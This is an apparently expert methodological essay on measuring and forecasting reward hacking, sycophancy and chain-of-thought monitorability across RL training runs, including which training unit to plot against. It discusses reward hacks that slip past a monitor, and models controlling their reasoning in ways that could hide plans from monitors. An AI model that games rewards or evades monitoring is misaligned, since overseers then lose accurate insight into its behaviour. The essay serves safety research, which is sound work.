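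Soubki and colleagues found that the pressure on internal features changed quickly during training. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on grade-school math for 20 steps and tracked 15 features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity. Features that correlated with reward before training generally became stronger, and those that correlated with failure generally became weaker. These changes leveled off around steps 3 to 5, while the model kept getting better at math. A feature's initial correlation with reward predicted the direction of its change fairly well but predicted the size poorly.

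If g changes over the interval, the steps formula still holds with the average value of g, so a researcher doesn't need g's whole history. Someone who has only the starting checkpoint has to guess that average.

The value of g also depends on how broadly one defines the behavior. Suppose hacks have an advantage of 0.5 and the developer subtracts 1 point for every hack that a monitor catches. If the monitor catches 60% of hacks, their average advantage falls to −0.1, and the equation predicts that hacking declines. But the hacks that the monitor misses still have an advantage of 0.5. They can spread while hacking as a whole becomes rarer, and the total would start to rise only once they made up most hacks. A researcher would need separate values of g for caught and missed hacks, although missed ones are by definition hard to count.

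A single value of g also does not show which part of training creates the pressure. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* addresses this with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published it on December 3, 2026. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team verified it on several RL pipelines and models. They want to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can remove the cause, and to give a common basis to a debate that has relied mostly on qualitative arguments. Such a breakdown would help show whether a pressure found in a small run also exists in a large one.

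### Behaviors that no one has seen yet

The approach is hardest to apply to behaviors that are too rare to observe. If a behavior doesn't appear in 3,000 test episodes, its rate is probably below 0.1%, but it could be 0.09% or one in a billion. In the invented run above, a behavior that starts at 0.1% reaches 10% after about 10,500 steps, and one that starts at 0.01% takes about 105,000. We therefore can't tell from the test whether the behavior will emerge during the run.

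Such a test can still give a lower limit on the time to onset. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, g can't exceed 1. Suppose the invented run had a g of 0.5. In the worst case, an unseen behavior would start at 0.1% with a g of 1 and reach 10% after about 5,300 steps, so a developer could plan to test again well before that. The limit assumes that κη is the same for the new behavior as for the one used to fit it, and that the software doesn't rescale rewards. GRPO rescales them, which can push the effective advantage above 1.

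A behavior can also grow without ever appearing in training, because all episodes share the same weights. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give a formula for this. If training reinforces episode j, the log-probability of another episode i changes by approximately

learning rate × advantage of j × (Uᵢ · Uⱼ)

where U is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that episode more likely. The product in parentheses is positive if the two directions are similar. On math problems, pairs of answers that used the same solution method had much more positive products than pairs that used different methods, which were weakly or negatively linked. Training on one kind of cheating could thus make a similar kind more likely before the model has tried it once. Reflection AI's equation has no term for this, so the onset could come earlier than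 the limit of 5,300 steps suggests.

### Who can measure the pressure

To calculate g, a researcher needs training episodes, the reward for each episode and a way to recognize the behavior. Developers log the first two. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misalignment across training steps, partly to decide whether to continue a run. OpenAI could estimate g for each sign throughout a run by combining this tracking with the rewards for the same episodes.

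Outsiders can download an open-weight model and measure how often it misbehaves, but the graders and training tasks are usually private, and the published weights may not be the checkpoint from which RL started. An outsider could invent a plausible grader and measure g with that, but this is risky. In the sycophancy experiment, raising the accuracy of the hints from 25% to 50% took the model from ignoring wrong hints to following nearly all of them.

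Some outsiders are now getting more access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms under which six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will see training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions during training. One claim they will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, which amounts to asking whether g for subversion was above zero. Apollo will publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, so other researchers may learn whether the pressure existed but not how strong it was.

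## How does the unit hide or exaggerate a safety trend?

Researchers who can't measure the selection pressure on a behavior usually plot the behavior against run size, and the unit they pick can change their forecast for a larger run. Suppose that in the invented example described earlier, the final model hacks its reward in 5% of test episodes after Run A and in 40% after Run B. A developer plans Run C, which repeats B with ten times as many steps. If nothing else changes, C will also have ten times as many episodes, tokens and FLOPs as B.

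### Four forecasts from two runs

One simple way to forecast is to fit a straight line to the log-odds of hacking against the logarithm of the unit. A rate of 5% is −2.944 in log-odds and 40% is −0.405, so hacking rose by 2.539 from A to B. Each tenfold increase in the unit then adds

slope = 2.539 ÷ log₁₀(B ÷ A)

and since C has ten times as much of everything as B,

log-odds for C = −0.405 + slope

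Run B has 10 times as many steps as A, and log₁₀(10) is 1, so the slope measured in steps is 2.539. The log-odds for C are then 2.134, which converts to a rate of e^2.134 ÷ (1 + e^2.134), or 89%. B used 10,000 times as many FLOPs as A, and log₁₀(10,000) is 4, so the slope measured in FLOPs is 0.635. The log-odds for C are then 0.23, which converts to a rate of 56%.

| Unit | B ÷ A | Rise in log-odds per tenfold | Forecast for C | Run length at which hacking reaches 90%, as a multiple of B |
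|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10 | 2.54 | 89% | 11 |
| Episodes | 80 | 1.33 | 72% | 89 |
| Tokens | 800 | 0.87 | 62% | 950 |
| FLOPs | 10,000 | 0.63 | 56% | 12,600 |

All four lines pass through both points, so the data give no reason to prefer one. The forecasts differ because B had more steps than A, larger batches, longer episodes and a larger model, while C adds only steps. Fitting the line to steps attributes the whole rise in hacking to the tenfold increase in steps, which C repeats, whereas fitting it to FLOPs spreads the rise over all four changes, only one of which C repeats.

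The example assumes that the amount of RL explains the whole difference between 5% and 40%. If B's tasks were easier to hack, or its base policy already hacked more often, all four slopes are too steep. The example also assumes that the line stays straight beyond B and that answers don't get longer in C.

Sampling error is a smaller problem here than the choice of unit. If the 5% came from 200 test episodes, the true rate could plausibly lie between 2.7% and 9%. The forecast from steps would then range from 82% to 94%, and the forecast from FLOPs from 52% to 60%.

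### Axes that change the shape of a trend

On a linear axis, every step has the same width, so a straight line means that each step adds the same amount to the log-odds. On a logarithmic axis, every tenfold increase has the same width, so a straight line means that the thousandth step adds only a tenth as much as the hundredth.

For a run twice as long as Run B, a line fitted to steps forecasts hacking in 92% of episodes on a linear axis and 59% on a logarithmic one. For Run C, linear fits in all four units forecast hacking in over 99.99% of episodes, so agreement between units is not evidence that a forecast is right.

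The choice of axis scale can create or remove a plateau. If a behavior increases by the same amount with every doubling of steps, it changes as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. On a linear axis, the increase would seem to have nearly stopped by the later steps.

The unit on the vertical axis can mislead too. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives OpenAI's figures for controllability, or how often a model can follow instructions about its written reasoning. The rate was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. In percentage points, the second increase was about three times the first, which looks like acceleration. In log-odds, the second increase was slightly smaller than the first (2.1 versus 2.4).

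Log-odds can also exaggerate a trend. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% increases the log-odds about as much as a rise from 33% to 50%, but in a test of 1,000 episodes, a single extra case could produce the rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Comparing only final checkpoints hides changes that reverse during a run. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained models on worked solutions to math and coding problems. In one example, sycophancy shifted early in training and later moved partway back, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints would understate how far it had moved.

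Pooling models of different sizes can even reverse a trend. In this invented example, each step of the larger model uses 100 times as many FLOPs:

| Model | Steps | FLOPs | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 10¹⁹ | 10% |
| Small | 2,000 | 10²⁰ | 20% |
| Large | 200 | 10²¹ | 4% |
| Large | 2,000 | 10²² | 8% |

Hacking doubles in both runs, but a single line fitted to all four points falls by 0.25 in log-odds for every tenfold increase in FLOPs, because the larger model hacks less and uses more compute. A line fitted to the same points against steps rises by 0.77 for every tenfold increase. A researcher who plotted only the two final checkpoints against FLOPs would conclude that more RL reduces hacking. Fitting a separate starting level for each model would recover the rise.

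### Published findings that seem to disagree

Many models reason in writing before they answer, and a second model can read this chain of thought for signs of deception or hacking. Monitorability is how well this monitor can predict what the first model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) suggests that RL at current scales does little harm to monitorability. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that the effect depends on the training data. In OpenAI's follow-up, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale. Elcock and colleagues found that RL barely changed most of the alignment measures they tracked.

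| Study | Horizontal axis | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Progress through a run | Two frontier runs | Monitorability rises in early steps, then changes little |
| Xiong and colleagues | Steps | 800 steps, models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters | Early gain, followed by a smaller gain, none or a decline |
| Wang, Low and colleagues | Stage of training and model generation | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | RL can increase controllability |
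| Elcock and colleagues | Steps | 150 to 200 steps, models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | Small shifts in most measures |

Steps, episodes, tokens and FLOPs all increase throughout a run, so switching between them can't turn a rise into a fall. The early rise in OpenAI's two runs would therefore appear in any of these units.

The flat stretch that followed is harder to interpret because the announcement doesn't give the size of either run. If the early rise took the first tenth of the steps, the flat stretch would cover 90% of a linear axis but only one tenfold increase on a logarithmic axis. The flat stretch would then be strong evidence about a slightly longer run but weak evidence about one ten times as long. OpenAI warns that two runs are only two data points and that much larger runs could still reduce monitorability.

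### Early gains in small runs

Xiong and colleagues used RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. To measure monitorability, they added misleading hints to test questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had chosen a particular wrong answer. A monitor then read the model's reasoning and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. Their score, which OpenAI also uses, is roughly

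score = share of real influences detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of influences and correctly clears 90% of the other cases scores 0.72.

The table shows the average gains for the two models. The problem counts come from the paper's description of its datasets. The number of passes is based on the assumption that the paper's batch size of 128 means 128 prompts per step. If so, each 800-step run used 102,400 prompts and 1.6 million episodes.

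| Training data | Problems | Passes through the data by step 800 | Largest gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four subjects | 18,600 | 5.5 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 13,600 | 7.5 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 5,000 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Instruction following | 5,000 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Math | 5,000 | 20 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 3,600 | 28 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

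Xiong and colleagues conclude that gains come mainly in the early steps and that varied data helps sustain them. A logarithmic axis weakens the first conclusion for the run on all four subjects. Steps 300 to 800 cover 0.43 of a tenfold increase on that axis, so the gain of 0.09 there equals 0.21 per tenfold increase in steps. Growth at that rate from about step 58 to step 300 would also produce the early gain of 0.15. In the math runs the score fell, so changing the axis doesn't weaken the conclusion for them.

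The number of passes through the data could also explain the sustained gains. At step 800, the mixed run on all four subjects had gone through its problems as many times as the math run had by step 215. Measured in passes, the whole mixed run would therefore count as early training for the math run. The late gains also shrink almost steadily as the number of passes increases. The experiment can't separate the effects of variety and repetition, but a math run on 18,600 different problems could.

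The early gain may also be inflated, because it is measured from the starting score to the highest score in the first 300 steps. Even if the true score never changed, random variation would make the highest of several measurements exceed the first.

The choice of which questions to score is a less obvious source of error. Xiong and colleagues score a question only if the model gives the hinted answer more often with the hint than without it, and they judge this from only a few responses per question. Suppose a hint has no effect and the model happens to choose the hinted wrong answer 10% of the time. With four responses in each condition, the question would pass the filter 24% of the time. The monitor would have no influence to detect, so the question would usually score near zero and pull the average down.

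RL makes a model's answers less random, which could raise the score by removing some of these cases. If the chance of picking the hinted answer fell from 10% to 2%, the share passing the filter would fall from 24% to 7%. Xiong and colleagues found that less random responses generally had higher monitorability. They interpret this as RL narrowing the model's reasoning to patterns that are easier to monitor. Guan, Wang and colleagues have since published a filter that makes the score more robust to noisy cases (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). Applying it to the same checkpoints would show how much of the early gain remains.

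Some other comparisons depend far more on the data than on the unit. After 400 steps on math with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average score was 0.39 with easy problems, 0.36 with medium ones and 0.21 with hard ones, although all three runs used the same number of episodes. Xiong and colleagues suspect that right answers were too rare on the hard problems. But they defined hard problems as those solved in 1 to 8 of 16 attempts, and even at a success rate of 1 in 16, 64% of groups of 16 would be informative. A shortage of informative groups is therefore a doubtful explanation, unless the 4,096-token limit cut off many answers that would otherwise have been right.

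Pooling runs with different length limits can mislead. Raising the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average score from 0.36 to 0.29 after the same number of steps. If the higher limit led to longer answers, that run also generated more tokens. Plotting the final checkpoints against tokens would then make it look as if more training lowers monitorability, even though math training raised it early within runs.

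Shorter reasoning isn't always easier to monitor, however. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) used three RL methods that push models to reason more briefly. Monitorability was mostly preserved. Where it fell, the reduction in reasoning length relative to the base model predicted the size of the drop better than absolute length did.

Unequal run lengths also affect a comparison by Xiong and colleagues. They trained a larger and a smaller model for 600 steps without instruction-following data, then for 600 steps on that data alone. The peak score was higher than in the mixed run, which used all four subjects, by 0.006 for the larger model and 0.066 for the smaller one. But the two-stage run had 1,200 steps in which to reach its peak, compared with 800 for the mixed run.

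These small runs don't clearly contradict OpenAI's. Both sets of runs show an early rise, and the small runs that stalled or declined most had the narrowest data. The variety of data in Beam's main run is closer to that of the small run on all four subjects, but Beam's run had about 60 times as many episodes. If other frontier runs are similar, the training data explain the difference between the studies at least as well as any choice of unit does.

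### Controllability within runs and across models

Unlike the earlier OpenAI work, the 2026 follow-up by Wang, Low and colleagues measures controllability and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning as stand-ins for monitorability. They found that both RL and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. A model that controls its reasoning well might be able to hide its plans from a monitor.

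In March 2026, OpenAI and university researchers had reported the opposite trend, with controllability quickly decreasing with more post-training. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, it fell more than tenfold as the number of RLVR steps increased. Changing the unit can't turn a fall within a run into a rise, so the difference between the two findings must come from something else, such as the model, the tasks or the training data.

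The rise from 1.7% to 60.9% across OpenAI's recent models compares different models, so it could occur even if controllability fell during every RL run, as long as each new model started from a higher level. Some evidence suggests that pretraining and model design matter. The March study found higher controllability in larger open-weight models. Wang, Low and colleagues found that better text prediction before RL, and some changes in architecture, help models solve problems without written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also reports a strong correlation between that ability and how well the base model predicts text. Plotting successive models against their RL compute would attribute the effects of all these differences to RL.

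Longer reasoning may explain part of the fall in controllability within runs. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of obeying an instruction in each 100 tokens of reasoning, independently of the rest. It would obey throughout 60% of 1,000-token chains but only 8% of 5,000-token chains. If RL lengthened the reasoning from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, controllability would fall almost eightfold even though the chance of obeying in each 100 tokens stayed the same. OpenAI's figures for its three recent models avoid most of this problem because they cover only chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

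Controllability also differs from evasion. According to Inc. Russia's report on the follow-up, models with more control were no better at evading monitors in some tests. A run could therefore raise controllability without changing monitorability, and both OpenAI findings would be correct.

### Small drift after short runs

Elcock and colleagues measured 15 aspects of alignment, including refusals, sycophancy, hallucination and power-seeking. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning (RL) method, to train four models on math for 150 steps and on code for 200, and compared them with models given supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same tasks. Averaged over the two tasks, the RL models' scores changed by 1.53 percentage points per measure and the SFT models' by 4.96. Of 60 combinations of model and measure, only 3 clearly shifted under RL, compared with 18 under SFT. All three RL shifts were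 in the largest model, which became better at resisting jailbreaks and less prone to stereotypes but hallucinated more.

Whether the SFT or RL models had more training depends on the unit. The study matched the two methods roughly by passes through the data. The RL runs trained on 14 to 15 times as many responses as the SFT runs had examples, because each prompt got 16 responses. But SFT used more steps and higher learning rates. If SFT's learning rate ended at zero, its summed learning rate was about 4.7 times that of RL on math and 2.1 times on code. SFT's drift was 3.2 times as large as RL's, and differences in the size and number of updates might explain some of that gap. RL's tendency to stay closer to the base policy, which Shenfeld and colleagues found, might explain the rest.

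The result also depends on measuring drift in percentage points. Elcock and colleagues counted a measure as unchanged if they could show that it had moved by less than 5 points. A behavior that rose from 1% to 4% could pass that test even though it had become four times as common, a gain of 1.4 in log-odds. A rise from 50% to 53% is also 3 points but adds only 0.12 in log-odds. Averaging math and code runs can hide changes too, since a rise of 6 points in one and a fall of 6 in the other average to zero.

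Whether the runs were short also depends on the unit. Reward had stopped rising in almost all of them, so they were nearly complete when measured by progress on the task. At 128 prompts per step, they had 307,200 episodes on math and 409,600 on code, somewhat more than Run A, but Beam's main run had at least 240 times as many.

Suppose a behavior rose from 1% to 2% over the last tenfold increase in training, which this study would probably have counted as no change. Suppose also that a frontier run has 10 times as many steps and 300 times as many episodes. If the behavior's log-odds kept rising at the same rate per tenfold increase, the forecast would be 4% based on steps and 10% based on episodes. The small average drift is compatible with either forecast, and with no further rise.

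## How can a researcher test which unit transfers?

To settle a disagreement between forecasts based on different units, researchers can do several small training runs, fit the behavior rate against each candidate unit, and check which fit best predicts a larger run left out of the fitting. The small runs must differ in batch size, response length and model size, because steps, episodes, tokens and FLOPs all rise together within a single recipe. That is why Cheng and colleagues reached broadly similar conclusions when they fitted the same scores against GPU-hours and against steps. Khatri and colleagues forecast each run from the earlier part of that same run, so they didn't compare units across model sizes either.

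### Four units in one equation

If a run takes one optimizer step per batch and trains on every token it generates, its FLOPs are about 8 × N × S × B × L. Here N is the number of active parameters, S the number of steps, B the episodes per step and L the mean tokens per episode. On a logarithmic scale this product becomes a sum, so one equation covers all four input units:

rise in log-odds = a + k₁ × log₁₀(S) + k₂ × log₁₀(B) + k₃ × log₁₀(L) + k₄ × log₁₀(N)

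The rise is measured from each model's own behavior rate before RL, which avoids the pooling error described earlier. Choosing a unit means fixing the ratios between the four coefficients.

| Unit | Steps (k₁) | Episodes per step (k₂) | Tokens per episode (k₃) | Parameters (k₄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps × √(episodes per step) | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Episodes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
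| Tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| FLOPs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose ten times as many steps raise the log-odds of hacking by 1.2. Making the batch eight times as large at the same step count should then add nothing if steps are the right unit, or 1.2 × log₁₀(8) = 1.08 if episodes are. If the measured rise is 0.54, batch size counts half as much as steps, and the second row of the table fits best.

Which unit transfers depends on how the learning rate changes with batch size. The earlier learning-rate-weighted expression was steps × learning rate × √(episodes per step). With a fixed learning rate, it matches the second row. If the researcher raises the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, it grows in proportion to the total number of episodes instead. The small runs and the large one therefore have to use the same rule for setting the learning rate.

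Two values each of batch size, length and model size make eight combinations. A team that can run only four can choose the one with all three values low and the three that each raise two of them. Those four are enough to estimate each factor's effect separately, provided that the effect doesn't depend on the other factors. Length is the hardest factor to vary alone, because a higher length limit lets the policy finish answers that the old limit cut off, which changes the rewards as well as the token count.

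The equation omits KL divergence because nobody can set it in advance. A researcher can still compare KL with the other units by forecasting the large run's KL before training and counting any error in that forecast against it. The researcher can also include selection pressure in the comparison, using the equation that Reflection AI checked against reward gains in 318 runs.

### Scoring the forecasts

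*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* treats prediction as the main value of a scaling law. This 2026 study fits its laws to small experiments and checks them at 10 to 100 times the training FLOPs. The nearest published example for a safety behavior is SimHack's forecast for the larger of its two models. Deng and colleagues could use samples from that model before RL, but nothing from its training.

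Variation between repeated runs limits how accurate any forecast can look, as the 23.5% error of the five real runs in the SimHack comparison showed. A researcher therefore needs several seeds (repeats with different random choices) of both the small and the large runs, and settings that differ enough to be distinguished despite the noise. Noise of 24% could easily hide the effect of a batch 20% larger, but it won't hide the effect of a batch eight times larger, where forecasts based on steps and on episodes can differ eightfold.

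The behavior also has to appear in the held-out runs. One of the eight SimHack recipes, which used a lower learning rate, has an error of exactly zero for both the simulator and the five real runs. Deng and colleagues recorded the last step as the onset whenever hacking never reached 50%, so probably none of those runs reached it and every method was right by default. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error rises from 11.3% to 12.9%.

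Checkpoints from one run are not independent measurements. A run that by chance starts hacking early will probably be ahead at the next checkpoint too. If m is the number of checkpoints per run and ρ the correlation between them, a standard approximation is

effective number of measurements = number of checkpoints ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Eight settings with three seeds make 24 runs. With 20 checkpoints per run and a correlation of 0.8 within each run, the 480 checkpoints provide about as much information as 30 independent ones. The researcher should therefore leave out whole runs when testing a fit and resample whole runs when calculating uncertainty. Leaving out single checkpoints would make almost any unit look good, because neighboring checkpoints in the same run have nearly the same results.

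A unit can also easily look good by luck. Five units on linear and logarithmic axes give ten candidates. If ten useless candidates each had an independent 10% chance of landing within the noise, at least one would do so 65% of the time. A researcher can avoid this by writing down the unit, the axis and the formula before the large run starts. A team that wants to compare many candidates can use one large run to choose among them and a second to confirm the choice.

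The test need not take a prohibitive amount of compute. By Deng and colleagues' figures, ten runs of the smaller model took about 133 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, and one run of the larger model took about 49. At those rates, 24 runs of the smaller model and five held-out runs of the larger one would take around 560 GPU-hours, though large batches and long answers would raise the total considerably.

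The test has to measure the behavior being studied, because a unit that works for reward may fail for hacking. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) reports that the average reward curve stayed roughly the same when the number of answers per prompt changed, in three models and at two group sizes, which favors steps over episodes as the unit. But in SimHack's training runs, more answers per problem could make hacking take over in fewer steps. A natural explanation, from Deng and colleagues, is that a rare hack has to turn up before training can reinforce it. If a policy hacks a problem 0.5% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains a hack in 8% of cases and a group of 64 in 27%.

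Their runs could also help show whether steps or episodes are the better unit. Each step used 16 problems with 16, 32 or 64 answers per problem, so a step contained between 256 and 1,024 episodes. If episodes are the right unit, hacking should take over in a quarter as many steps with 64 answers as with 16. The researchers measured onset only in steps, but they plan to release records of every step, so others could make the comparison without training any models.

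### Do the curves fall on one line?

A related test uses the whole curve. If a unit is right, runs of different sizes should trace the same line when plotted against it. Physicists call this a collapse, and Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a striking example in ordinary supervised training. They trained transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict chess moves or generated images, and rescaled each model's loss curve:

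normalized loss = (loss − L₀) ÷ (final loss − L₀)

L₀ is the estimated loss that no model in the family can get below. The horizontal axis showed the fraction of training completed. The curves nearly coincided. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the normalized curves for models of different sizes differed less than those from repeated runs of a single model, for up to the last half of training.

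The choice of unit determines how long each model trains. In the chess experiment, the best training length grew with model size to the power 1.02, so the curves matched when plotted against something very close to tokens per parameter. When Qiu and colleagues introduced a modest error by changing the power to 1.2, the curves no longer matched. A model eight times as large trains on 8.3 times as many tokens with a power of 1.02, and 12.1 times as many with a power of 1.2.

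*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to language models of 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves coincided only when every size had the same tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule and the same optimizer timescale, which is the fraction of the run over which the optimizer in effect averages its updates. Meta's Llama 2 models differ in tokens per parameter and timescale, and their curves don't coincide. A collapse therefore tests the unit and the rest of the recipe together, and if the curves don't coincide, a researcher can't tell from that alone whether the unit or the rest of the recipe is the cause.

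Both studies concern pretraining-style loss, which training lowers directly, and their rescaling would hide the differences that matter most to a safety researcher. Dividing by the final value makes all the curves end at the same point, so runs that finish with hacking rates of 5% and 50% could match perfectly. Plotting against the fraction of training completed also removes the difference between steps and episodes, since a run with a constant batch size is halfway through both at the same moment. For a behavior, it is better to plot the rise in log-odds against the unit itself and compare the spread between settings with the spread between seeds.

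Suppose hacking reaches 10% at step 800 with 128 episodes per step, and at step 130 with 1,024 episodes per step. The step counts differ by more than a factor of six, but the episode counts, 102,400 and 133,120, differ by a factor of only 1.3. If repeated runs of one setting also differ by a factor of about 1.3, episodes transfer as well as any unit could be expected to.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to such a test for a safety behavior. A weak verifier model checked answers against a list of criteria, and a separate reference panel judged whether the verifier was right to give credit. At the first checkpoint, the panel rejected about 39% of the newly credited criteria. That share rose by around 25 points over training for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Based on the stated hardware and durations, the 7B run took roughly 580 GPU-hours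 and the 32B run about 3,100, although the 32B run had fewer steps. Similar rises with such different amounts of compute suggest that GPU-hours are a poor unit for comparing model sizes. However, with only one run per size, a researcher can't separate the effect of steps from that of episodes or tokens.

### Matching on reward or capability

A researcher can also ignore run size and compare models at the same skill level. For example, they might take the first checkpoint from each run that solves 60% of held-out problems, then compare hacking rates. This controls for anything that only changes the speed of learning, such as batch size, learning rate or the use of adapters. It suits questions about the training recipe, such as whether one grader leads to more hacking than another in equally skilled models.

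Matching on skill can also hide the effect of RL. Suppose that after 100,000 episodes a model solves 40% of problems and hacks 5% of the time, and after 400,000 it solves 60% and hacks 20% of the time. Suppose also that it hacks more only because greater skill helps it find loopholes. Models matched at 60% would then hack equally often, regardless of their training. The researcher would conclude that more RL has no effect on hacking, even though it quadrupled the rate.

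A sensible study compares runs both at equal episodes and at equal skill. If two runs differ in hacking by 15 points at equal episodes but by 5 points at equal skill, skill may account for about 10 points of the difference. That estimate is valid only if nothing else influences both skill and hacking, and pretraining could easily influence both when the models differ. Shen and colleagues found that performance after a given amount of RL compute closely tracks pretraining loss, with correlations of −0.93 to −0.99. Matching on skill can therefore pair a lightly trained model with a heavily trained one, as it would with Llama 4 Scout and the 8B model.

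The measure of skill must not count hacks as successes. In SimHack's environments, code earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing either the real tests or the check that the loophole exposed, so an honest solution and a successful hack both scored 3.5. Two runs with equal reward could differ greatly in honest skill. Deng and colleagues also report clean accuracy, the share of answers that are correct without hacking, which would be a better basis for matching runs.

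### Working without frontier compute

Some developers of open models release checkpoints from several stages of training. The Allen Institute for AI did so for Tülu 3 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. There is a checkpoint after SFT, another after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and a third after RL with verifiable rewards.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used these checkpoints in *Chunky Post-Training* to follow habits that the model had picked up from accidental patterns in its SFT data. For example, the model gave very short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, and it wrote code with no introduction when a prompt contained the words "Write a Python function". The researchers measured how much more often a habit appeared when they added its trigger to a prompt. Some habits grew stronger through DPO and RL while others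 grew weaker, and the researchers found no simple rule that would have predicted the changes. The habits generally didn't disappear.

This is a reason not to assume that every behavior follows a curve that researchers can fit. It is weaker evidence that no unit would work, because the three training stages don't represent three amounts of RL. Only the change from the DPO checkpoint to the final one reflects RL, and two points can't reveal the shape of a trend. The three model sizes showed no obvious pattern either. Murray and colleagues suspect that the DPO data would explain some of the changes, since it favors some features over others. That explanation concerns selection pressure, which run size doesn't measure. A developer could help researchers test candidate units by releasing several checkpoints from within the RL run, along with the rewards.

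Hosted training services let researchers run experiments on models too large for their own hardware. Thinking Machines Lab launched one, Tinker, in 2025. Tinker trained LoRA adapters, so researchers need to check its results against full training before applying them to a frontier run.

Outside researchers can test a unit on a frontier run only if they work inside a developer, like Apollo Research's staff at OpenAI. They could measure how a behavior changes with each unit across the developer's smaller runs, use each trend to predict the behavior in the frontier run, and publish only the size of each unit's error. Other researchers would learn which unit worked without the developer having to reveal how large the run was.

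### What to report

A study can help readers who prefer a different unit by publishing the quantities needed to convert its results. The table lists the minimum, using the default SimHack training recipe as an example. The 4-billion-parameter runs averaged 193 steps, or 49,408 episodes. Given the length limit, they averaged fewer than 76 million generated tokens and, at 8 operations per parameter per token, less than 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. With the mean length, a reader could estimate these totals instead of only bounding them.

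| Report | What a reader can work out | Example from Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters, and whether all of them train | FLOPs | 0.6 or 4 billion; rank-32 LoRA |
| RL steps and optimizer steps | Steps, and how often the run reuses a batch | 193 steps on average for the 4B model |
| Prompts per step and episodes per prompt, both generated and trained on | Episodes | 16 × 16 |
| Mean tokens per episode at several points in the run | Tokens, and how a token axis would bend the curve | Limit of 1,536; no mean |
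| Learning rate and schedule | Learning-rate-weighted steps | Peak of 7 × 10⁻⁵, 10 warmup steps, cosine decay |
| KL divergence, with its direction, prompts, estimator and whether it is per token or per response | How far the policy has moved | Penalty of 0.001; no measured divergence |
| Share of informative groups over time | How many episodes could teach the policy something | Calculable from the logged rewards |
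| Behavior rate before RL, with the number of samples | Starting log-odds | 1,024 samples per problem |
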